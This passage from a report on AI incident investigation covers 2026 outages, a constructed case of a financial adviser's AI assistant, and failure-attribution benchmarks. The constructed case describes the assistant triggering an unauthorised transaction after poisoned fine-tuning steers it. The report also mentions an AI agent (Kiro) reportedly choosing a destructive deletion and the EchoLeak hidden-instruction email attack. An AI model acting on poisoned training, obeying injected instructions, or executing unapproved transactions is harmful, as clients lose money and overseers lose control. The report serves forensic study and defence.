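- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. The remaining servers had to carry about 16% more each (1 / 0.86 = 1.16).

Together these triggered the defect. Servers froze, the system redirected their work to others, and those froze too. More than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

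Lamanna said the missing capacity had no impact on its own but still counted it as a factor. That is the right way to treat contributing causes, including both Kiro and the misconfigured role.

Microsoft's later report ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The company's president, Brad Smith, also denied a link to AI in an interview on 22 November, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). But he then described the outages across the country as "at least in substantial part" the "ripple effects" of AI. Press accounts of Microsoft's reports do not give the purpose of the July fix, so outsiders can't tell whether it closed a flaw that AI had found.

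The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) outage had the least connection to AI. On 13 November its contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of replacing an old copper line with fibre. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

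The parties still disagree about what failed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the routers, said of them, "They did not fail", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). On 30 November L3Harris blamed incompatibility between two types of router and said the recent upgrade to fibre had made the problem worse, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026).

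The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress, "We had a bad installation." According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), he explained that the technician did not know the fibre line was defective and carried on despite configuration difficulties, which sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has since requested an independent investigation and accused L3Harris of failing to hand over network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had had access to the logs since 14 November. None of these accounts involves AI or a security patch.

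The evidence about patches is stronger for the JPMorgan Chase outage, but incomplete. On Monday 16 November, the bank's customers had trouble reaching their accounts, and payments between Chase and other banks slowed. The bank blamed a software bug in an "on-premise hardware system" and said the problem was not "cyber-related", according to Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). An FBI official traced the trouble to a software release from earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*.

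In an interview on 22 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further. He attributed the glitch to security patches that banks were installing because of AI, and named JPMorgan (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Two days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security patching for the recent trouble at banks (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026).

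These explanations are compatible, because a faulty security patch is a software release with a bug. But on the day of the outage, JPMorgan confirmed only the bug. The claim that a patch caused the outage comes from Bessent and unnamed sources, and nobody has publicly identified the security flaw or shown that AI found it.

The NSA's public explanation was similarly broad. On 17 November it attributed the "temporary degradation" of some of its networks to scheduled routine maintenance. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA and the banking outages. Organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance, so here too the private account may just be more specific than the public one.

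### What customers heard

Microsoft sent its final customer updates early on 14 November. On 16 November, four days after the outage began, it published a short explanation and directed customers to their administration site for more detail. Claude Code's customers waited much longer, 28 days, to learn of the reasoning bug, though an outage that stops email is much harder to overlook.

Some Chase customers saw this message: "Some services aren't available. We're working on them. Please try back later." In a post on X, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Are US Banks Reporting Outages?* (2026), the bank said customers still had access to their accounts and funds, and that it hoped to resolve the problem by the end of the day. Some customers, however, couldn't log in or withdraw money. The bank said transactions were posting normally by evening.

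Customers of other banks also had delays, even though their own banks' systems were working. U.S. Bank told its clients that transfers through Zelle, a payment network shared by the large banks, might be slow. Someone whose rent payment had stalled could not learn from the general announcements whether it would still go through, and sending it again might mean paying twice.

One of Vicens and Anand's sources said the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked about communication to customers. Another said the Treasury and the OCC were calling banks within minutes of the first report, and that officials asked banks to tell customers that everything was under control and that they should not panic. Such a message can discourage people from rushing to withdraw cash, but officials asked for it while they were still checking whether the reassurance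 was justified.

The next day, the OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, called the outage "an isolated incident". According to one of the sources, the agency still planned to check that everything the banks had told it was correct. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, which covers Gould's testimony to Congress on 1 December, contains no finding on JPMorgan. Separately, the European Union has detailed rules on what banks must tell their clients.

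### When AI only finds the flaw

AI's alleged part in the November outages was less direct than Kiro's. Kiro reportedly carried out the deletion itself, while the models at the banks reportedly found flaws that people then hurried to fix. The named officials did not claim that AI wrote or installed the faulty patches. A denial that AI tools caused an outage can therefore be true even if the outage would not have happened without those tools.

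The but-for test is easier to apply to outages as a group than to any one of them. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to figures from The Wall Street Journal that Stanciuc cites. If every fix had the same small chance of causing an outage, the share of patch-related outages that would not have happened at the old pace would be

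1 − 170 / 1,400 = 88%

This rough illustration assumes that AI accounts for the whole increase and that fixes fail independently, although Microsoft releases many of them together. Less testing per patch would raise the share. Even if the 88% figure were accurate, it wouldn't show which outages made up that share, just as a higher accident rate on icy nights doesn't prove that ice caused a particular crash.

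| Outage | Would it have happened without AI? | Evidence that AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Probably not, if Kiro chose the deletion | Reported by unnamed sources; Amazon denies that AI was the cause |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Perhaps not | Amazon confirms the wrong advice but denies that AI was the cause |
| Microsoft 365 | Yes, according to Microsoft | Denied by Microsoft |
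| FAA | Yes, on every published account | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Unknown | Asserted by Bessent and unnamed sources; the bank confirmed only a bug |
| NSA | Unknown | Reported by unnamed sources; the agency confirmed only maintenance |

For the November outages, the question comparable to who set Kiro's permissions is who set the pace of patching. AI models may have found the flaws, but the organisations decided how many patches to install at once and how long to test them. Forlini's sources disagree about whether they decided badly. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation and not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares them to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

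The organisations were not entirely free to install patches more slowly, since attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws. However, only 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited, according to an expert whom Vicens and Anand quote. It may therefore be possible to install the most urgent patches at once and test the others for longer, although nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use.

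JPMorgan could resolve much of the uncertainty about its outage without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It would have to say whether the 16 November release contained a security patch, whether an AI model had found the flaw, and how much of its usual testing it had skipped, if any.

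## Reconstructing a failure of a financial adviser's AI assistant

Outsiders could not determine whether AI had contributed to Amazon's or JPMorgan's outages because the companies kept the relevant records to themselves. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain how investigators could use such records, and apply the whole process to one failure. They invented the firm and its failure, and chose both the evidence and the answer. The case therefore illustrates their method without testing it, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the method on a body of real investigations.

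In this case, a regulated financial advisory firm uses another company's AI assistant. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of documents it searches, the history of its conversations with customers, and a tool that executes transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

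The case includes no explicit promise to clients, but advisers ordinarily have to recommend suitable products and trade only with the client's authority. The firm has therefore failed its clients in two ways, by giving bad advice and by making an unauthorised transaction. These failures may have different causes.

### Saving what disappears first

The firm first has to stop further harm, which it can do without destroying evidence by cutting off the assistant's access to the transaction tool. Deleting a suspicious document or resetting the assistant might also help, but either would remove evidence, so the firm should make copies first.

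Investigators of ordinary computers start with the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

1. the working memory of the chips that run the model, which later requests overwrite
2. the context window, meaning the full text the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents
3. messages in transit between the assistant and its tools
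4. the memory of the servers that run the assistant's software
5. logs of requests and answers
6. the document store
7. saved traces of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. the model's weights (its learned values)
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model

The first four are usually lost unless someone recorded them at the time. A firm that notices the problem several weeks later has to rely on what it had already chosen to log.

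In the constructed case, the firm freezes the document store and exports its traces with timestamps and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that lets anyone check later whether the file has changed. But the frozen store shows only what it contained on the day of the copy. If an employee had replaced a corrupted entry the week before, the copy would not show the corruption. A store that keeps dated versions of every document avoids this problem.

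The model provider saves the weights and the data it used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The regulator has only transcripts and the reported names of the model versions, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to develop "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links each answer to the exact model, settings and documents behind it.

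Old logs may also have expired. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the steering had begun six weeks before anyone noticed, the first 12 days would be missing. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An advisory firm might well want such an agreement to protect client confidentiality, but would then have to keep the only complete copy itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that help with financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident. The law also sets minimum retention periods for some systems.

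### Rebuilding the sequence of events

The firm next arranges its records chronologically: the client's question, the documents the assistant retrieved, its answer, any order it sent, and the result of each policy check. The firm also has to establish where the details of each order came from.

An investigator can easily claim more than the records support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one run, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited its source as "in-3". The tool log contained the bill but did not show which record "in-3" referred to. Two language models then acted as investigators. Without a table linking such labels to records, one model, Sonnet, named a source in 26 of the 28 cases where it should have said the evidence was insufficient.

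Sonnet was right in 22 of those 26 cases. In a dispute, however, the other side can ask how the investigator knows, and the investigator needs more than a correct guess to answer. Both models did better once they had the table, which takes almost no storage space.

Reconstructing a failure requires files that people can connect to each other. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes an AI system that develops financial strategies. An AI auditor received 44 run records in different forms. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files were linked and arranged by stage of work, but none could be replayed when the same files lacked that structure.

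The firm also needs the client's original instructions to show that a transaction was unauthorised. Even in Yun and colleagues' simulated bank, fixed rules on authorisation left 277 of 694 runs unresolved.

### Where the causes may lie

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups, drawing on methods that aviation and other industries use to investigate human error. System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next, such as its training, its system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as an unclear request, a false document or a tool with too much access.

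The third group, cognitive errors, covers observable faults in how the agent handles a task. The term does not imply a human-like mind. The advisory firm's assistant might miss a warning in a file (observation), treat an advertisement as an independent assessment (understanding), give the product priority over the client's stated risk limit (decision-making), or send an order before the client confirms it (action).

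A cognitive error is the immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to that error. "The assistant ignored the client's risk limit" is therefore only the start of an explanation. If the limit never reached the context window, the firm has to fix how the assistant retrieves client information. If it did, the fault is more likely in the model or its instructions.

Outsiders often cannot reconstruct a failure. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway.

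They match each kind of record to the factors it can help test. The table does this for the advisory firm and also lists who would typically hold each record if the assistant's provider had built its product on another company's model. A contract can change who holds which records.

| Record | Helps to test | Adviser | Assistant's provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's messages and history | Context | Yes | Usually | For a limited time, if at all |
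| Dated versions of documents | Context | Yes | If it hosts the store | No |
| System prompt in force | System | If it wrote or can view it | Yes | For a limited time, if at all |
| Answers and tool calls | All three | Yes | Yes | Model's output only, for a limited time |
| Policy-check settings and results | System | Yes | If it runs the checks | No |
| Account state before and after the order | Context | Yes | Rarely | No |
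| Model's written reasoning | All three | Only if passed on | Sometimes | If retained |
| Exact model version and settings | All three | Often only a name | Partly | Yes |
| Weights, training data and change log | System | No | For its own fine-tuning | Yes |

The model's written reasoning is useful because it was produced before the action, unlike the "confession" at PocketOS. But it may not match the process that produced the answer, so investigators should check it against the other records before relying on it.

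### Rival explanations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several plausible causes and insist on including the possibility that nobody attacked the system. Each explanation leads the investigator to expect different evidence:

- Poisoned fine-tuning data: the steering starts when the provider introduces the fine-tuned model, and occurs even when the assistant has retrieved nothing about the product.
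- A corrupted document: the steering starts after someone changes an entry, and only in conversations that retrieved it.
- Prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the assistant reads: the bad conversations have such a text in common.
- A model update: behaviour changes on the day of the update, probably at other firms too.
- Weak authorisation: the transaction tool accepts orders that the client has not approved. This could explain the transaction but not the steering.
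- Ordinary error: the assistant makes similar mistakes about other products with persuasive descriptions.

The dates alone may rule out some of these explanations. If the first bad recommendation came a week before anyone changed the document, the change cannot have started the steering, although it may have made it worse.

### Changing one thing and running it again

A suspicious document might appear in every bad conversation because clients were asking about the product it describes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that, in general, an investigator cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished transcript. To tell them apart, the investigator has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

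*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes one way to find the step that caused a failure. The investigator keeps the run as it was up to a chosen step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue. After many repetitions, they compare how often the harm occurs with and without the change. According to Shah, the step that carries out the harm is usually not the one that led the agent to it. At the advisory firm, the assistant's last step was to place the order, but the decisive step may have been reading a document much earlier.

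Nobody can safely repeat the order on a client's real account, so the firm needs a simulated version of the transaction tool. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that re-executes later steps where a program can run them and otherwise predicts their results. Predicted results are weaker evidence because they may differ from what the real tool would have done.

In the constructed case, the firm finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering. That doesn't clear the document, because it may have worked together with the poisoned fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated tests produce these rates of steering:

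| | Model without the fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Document removed | 1% | 20% |
| Document present | 2% | 60% |

The document adds one percentage point with the ordinary model and 40 with the fine-tuned model. The firm can remove the document, but it needs the provider's help to change the fine-tuning, so neither company can fill in the whole table alone.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide credit between steps that interact. It averages the effect of each factor with and without the other:

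document: (1 + 40) / 2 = 20.5 points

fine-tuning: (19 + 58) / 2 = 38.5 points

These add up to 59 points, the total rise from 1% to 60%, because the formula is designed that way. They are a poor guide to what a repair would achieve. Removing the document would lower the rate by 40 points and removing the fine-tuning would lower it by 58, so either repair alone would prevent most of the steering.

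The number of runs matters as much as the design. By the formula used for Claude Code's evaluations, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60% to 20% requires about 20 runs of each version, while a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300. In one case, Yun and colleagues tested a suspect input by running the system twice with it and twice without it. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs. Two runs without the incident are compatible with a true rate as high as 78%, since 0.22² is about 0.05, so the test could not show whether the input mattered.

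### Why an exact replay may fail

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable next word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that even at zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical requests about a quarter of the time.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a likely reason. Providers process requests from several customers together, and the size of the group can change the order of the hardware's calculations, which slightly changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model chooses, and everything after it may then differ. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, does not remove this effect.

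The system may also have changed since the incident. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers change commercial models without announcing it, which alters the models' outputs over time. A web page the assistant read may have disappeared, and the client's balance will be different.

An investigator can hold some conditions fixed by replaying the agent's run with frozen data. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes this controlled replay from a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again. But if the agent looks up something during the replay that it did not look up the first time, there is no stored answer, so the investigator needs a rule for such requests in advance.

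Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, also shows that an AI system can record the same decision in several runs but take different actions in each. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented problems with financial data three times each. It recorded the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs put the record in quarantine, but only the first called the tool that refers a problem to a human. For an adviser's client, that difference could determine whether a person stops a bad order.

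Some of the experiment's logs were also misleading. They gave the temperature for Anthropic's models as zero, although the program never sent that setting. The program also rewrote some logs, replacing the tools' results with empty lists. An investigator should therefore check that a log records what the software actually sent and received.

### What each investigator can conclude

The provider has white-box access, so it can examine the weights and training data. It can look for fine-tuning examples that promote the product, compare the model with an earlier version, and test for hidden triggers. In the constructed case, it traces the steering to poisoned examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence. They also warn that such tracing methods are often approximate in large models and do not automatically prove a cause. The grade would be easier to accept if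 the provider had repeated the fine-tuning without those examples and the steering had stopped. Even with full access to the model, the provider could not learn from it what the client had authorised.

The advisory firm has grey-box access, meaning it can examine logs, prompts, documents and tool calls, but not the model itself. It can establish what happened to each client and test the parts it controls, but it cannot distinguish poisoned training from another fault inside the model. As a partial remedy, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, suggests running the same prompts on the underlying model without the surrounding software. If the steering disappears, the investigator has reason to look at the software, the documents or the fine-tuning.

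The firm found, with medium confidence, that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. An unauthorised transaction still went through, so either the configuration allowed it or the order bypassed the checks. Poisoned training may explain why the assistant tried to sell the product, but the firm still has to explain why nothing stopped the sale.

The regulator starts with black-box access, which means it can see only the assistant's inputs and outputs. It can ask the assistant many questions, or study a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first. These methods can show a pattern of harmful advice, but not whether the cause lies in the model or in the material it was given. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the regulator's finding as low confidence, partly because the model has changed. That grade should apply only to the cause, because an authentic transcript is strong evidence that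 the assistant recommended the product on a given day, even if the provider has since changed the model.

Whoever first notices the harm often has the least access to the evidence that could best explain it. Before buying an assistant, an adviser can reduce this problem by requiring the provider to announce model changes, preserve records on request and answer an investigator's questions.

### Objections to keeping and sharing records

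Complete logs of a financial adviser's conversations contain debts, salaries and family disputes. Keeping the logs for years increases the damage if someone steals them. Removing names gives limited protection because attackers can sometimes work out whom the data describe, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes. Deleting details can make it impossible to trace the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who need them. That is a sensible compromise, and privacy is a poor reason to withhold a client's own conversation from that client.

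Trade secrets justify keeping weights and training data from the public, but not from every investigator. Ezell and colleagues propose supervised access on the developer's premises or through a special interface. This would help only investigators with the necessary expertise, which the researchers say some regulators may lack. The client needs much less information than an investigator, and a provider can disclose that its training data contained false examples without handing over the data.

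Security concerns do not justify a delay in telling a client that their money has moved, but they can justify a delay in publishing technical details. For example, other attackers could use the exact wording of a successful prompt injection until providers had fixed the weakness.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a candid report may become evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues say companies sometimes rely on lawyers more than safety engineers to limit their liability, and bury findings that could have prevented other failures. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim, and governments to change liability and court disclosure rules that reward concealment. Several contributors to their report work for insurers, which would benefit from better data, but clients would benefit too. In the meantime, a firm can state what happened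 to an account without conceding every legal claim that might follow.

### What to tell the client

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's firm files a report on the incident, with its findings graded by confidence. They mention regulators, courts and internal decision-makers as recipients of such findings, but not the clients.

Sidhu and colleagues compare several existing forms for reporting incidents to authorities, which offer some guidance on how much to say about causes. The initial report to the European Commission covers what went wrong and the likely cause, while definitive root causes are left to the final report. The OECD's framework includes from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues note that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. Their own template separates what the system did from why, marks many entries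 as known, estimated or unknown, and links the initial report to later ones.

The same approach would suit clients. A first notice would report the transaction itself. A second, after the provider's findings, might read as follows, with invented details:

> On 3 June, our AI assistant moved $20,000 from your index fund into an income note without your approval. We believe the note is fraudulent. We estimate that the money would now be worth $20,400 if it had stayed in the fund. The assistant also recommended the note to you on 21 and 28 May. Please do not rely on that advice. The assistant's provider has found false examples in its training data, which probably caused the recommendations. Our own checks should have stopped the order but did not. We do not yet know who created the false examples, or whether a document in our files contributed. We have disconnected the assistant from all client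 accounts. By 20 June we will pay $20,400 into your fund and refund all fees. You do not need to make a claim or give up any rights. We enclose your conversations and the record of the order, and will write again by 30 June. If you disagree with our figures, you can ask for an independent review.

The estimate includes the fund's growth because returning only the original $20,000 would leave the client $400 worse off. The letter also describes the firm's failure separately from the provider's.

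Clients who bought the product themselves after the assistant recommended it need a different letter. They authorised the purchase, but on bad advice, so the firm has to review what the assistant told them and offer compensation where that advice led to the loss. Clients who received the recommendation and did nothing need a warning, since they might act on it later. The firm has to search every conversation about the product, not just the list of transactions, to find all of these clients.

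The search will miss some cases if logs have expired or the assistant described the product without naming it, so the notice should ask clients to report any other advice that seemed strange. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

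## Experiments on finding the step at which an AI agent failed

The advisory firm's investigators had to find the assistant's first mistake in a long record of its work. An expert can do this by reading the whole record, but a company that runs thousands of agents needs a faster way. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can find the mistake instead, a task they call failure attribution.

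### The agent and the decisive step

A failure attribution tool takes the trace of a failed run and must identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step. Many systems have several agents with different jobs, such as searching the web and writing code, and each agent may act many times in one run.

Most studies define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For a run with steps 1 to T:

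t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

The steps before t* stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. Researchers compare the tool's answers with the correct labels and report two measures:

agent accuracy = runs with the right agent / all runs

step accuracy = runs with exactly the right step / all runs

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents had to count the films shared by two top-ten rankings.

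- Step 12: an agent called WebSurfer retrieves the correct table. It has *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below.
- Step 16: an agent called Assistant compares the rankings, but leaves out *Demon Slayer* and counts *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten.
- Step 19: the run produces the answer five. The right answer is six.

The decisive step is the comparison at step 16. The wrong number appears at step 19, but it follows correctly from that comparison. A tool that answered "Assistant, step 17" would be marked correct on the agent but incorrect on the step.

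Such delays cause errors in tools that judge each step separately. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can show stronger signs of failure than the decisive step, because they inherit its mistake.

### The first benchmark

The standard test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs published in 2025. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, give its composition: 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents, with 8.7 steps on average, and 58 by a hand-built team, with 51.6. Experts read the runs and labelled one agent and one step in each. The researchers then tried three ways of prompting a language model:

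- All at once: the model receives the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model receives one more step at a time and decides whether the decisive error has happened yet.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent that caused a failure and only 14.2% in identifying the step. A random guess finds the step in a nine-step run 11% of the time.

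Deng and colleagues tested the three methods again on all 184 runs, using newer models, and compared them with their own method, DeFA. DeFA first maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. These are the results with GLM-5.2.

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
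| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA is far better at finding the exact step, but reading everything at once gets within three steps almost as often as DeFA does. Getting within three steps is of limited use, because a margin of three on either side can cover seven steps of a nine-step run.

Models released in 2026 do better than those of 2025 even with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When (63 short runs and 28 long ones). GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short runs, 52.4%, and Opus 4.8 had the best on the long ones, 39.3% (11 of 28). Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs but the right step in only 35.7%. Opus 4.8's result is compatible with a true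 accuracy anywhere from about 24% to 58%, so the test is too small to be a basis for choosing between these models.

### What raises accuracy

Better records help more than any single refinement of the method. The Who&When traces contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, even a developer could not reliably identify the error from the outputs alone. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with the inputs, configuration and tool logs included. They gave the traces to an investigating agent that could search them. Including the inputs and configuration raised the share of runs in which it named the right step from 17% to 30%, and the share in which it named the right agent from 54% to 66%.

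The same investigating agent found more of the decisive steps when it had the right answer to the original task (30.3%) than when it did not (26.1%). A firm may know that its agent gave bad advice without knowing what the right advice was, so 26.1% is the better guide for such a firm.

Chen and colleagues also let the investigating agent check suspected errors by rerunning the system from a chosen step. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220. The gain may be small because the agent only tests steps it has already flagged.

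A rerun can also mislead if the saved state it starts from is incomplete. For *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, two researchers at Salesforce saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers stored it too. An investigator should therefore first rerun the failure with nothing changed and compare it with the original record, because reruns can match one another and still differ from the original.

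Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, look at how agents use information as well as where they got it. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the American presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the answer. A map of dependencies links the steps but does not show which of them introduced the error. BLADE proceeds in three stages:

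1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. It takes at most two of these sources per step and checks whether the agent used them faithfully, misread them, passed on an existing error or repaired one.
3. It chooses the decisive step from the whole run, with these findings as evidence that it may overrule.

All three stages use Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. With no access to the right answers, BLADE found the decisive step in 54.0% of the short Who&When runs and 31.0% of the long ones. Jev found it in 50.0% and 24.1% when it read everything at once, and in 51.6% and 27.6% when it also had the map of dependencies. Binary search matched BLADE's 31.0% on the long runs, so the extra work does not always improve accuracy.

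Scores are much higher on errors that researchers plant. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and inserted an error there, which produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. However, Guo and colleagues found that a stored field revealed the altered step in 636 of the 811 runs they used from one agent system. After they removed the field, BLADE still found 80.9% of the altered steps in that system's runs. Planted errors therefore seem easier to find than natural ones, and a provider that advertises 80% accuracy should say which kind it tested.

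Planted errors can also be used as training data. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on replayed and deliberately damaged runs. The model beat much larger general models on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18.18%.

For natural failures, the best tools now find the exact step in about half of the Who&When runs and in roughly 30% to 40% of the long ones. They name the right agent in about 70%. Deployed agents may produce much longer traces. Luo and colleagues tested their method on 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Across four main comparisons, it improved on the most accurate competing method by 1.84% to 3.26% and processed 66% to 90% less text. For a company that has to examine thousands of traces, the reduction in text matters more than the small gain in accuracy.

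### Whether there is one decisive step

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the experts' label is correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) tested that assumption with 289 failed runs and three experienced engineers. Each engineer marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, without seeing the others' marks. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one person expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

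Agreement is better when labellers have to choose one step by a strict rule. Chen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before discussing the difficult cases, the experts reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Even with a strict rule, they disagreed about the step 36% as often as people labelling at random would have.

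Disagreement between experts limits what an accuracy score can mean. If two careful experts name the same step in only 70% of runs, a tool that copied one of them perfectly would score 70% against the other. Some of the answers counted as errors by today's tools are probably defensible.

The step identified as the point of failure also depends on the rule used. Suppose one agent invents an exchange rate at step 5, and a second agent, assigned to check the figures, approves it at step 7. Step 5 is decisive under the usual definition, because correcting the rate there would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would choose step 7, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker approved the rate. If different companies supply the two agents, the choice of rule determines which company appears to be at fault.

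In some failed runs, no step meets the usual definition of a decisive step. If one agent misreads a table and another independently sends the report to the wrong person, correcting either mistake alone still leaves a failed run. The definition also doesn't cover partial effects when success depends on chance, as when correcting a step might raise the probability of success from 10% to 60%. The earliest decisive step is a useful convention for comparing tools, but it leaves out any other contributing causes.

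Some benchmarks now allow for this. *RecordRoute* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it matches any of several accepted agents and steps. For their benchmark, In and colleagues ask each model three times where the agent failed and rank the steps by how often the model names them. They then score the ranking from 0 to 1, and the score is higher when the steps that most experts marked are closer to the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining answers from different companies' models usually scored higher than asking one of the models repeatedly.

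In and colleagues conclude that the poor results were due to earlier benchmarks, not the models. This is only partly convincing. The models clearly do better than chance, but a score of 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and another language model, GPT-5.1, graded their explanations.

### The Replit agent's account of a deletion

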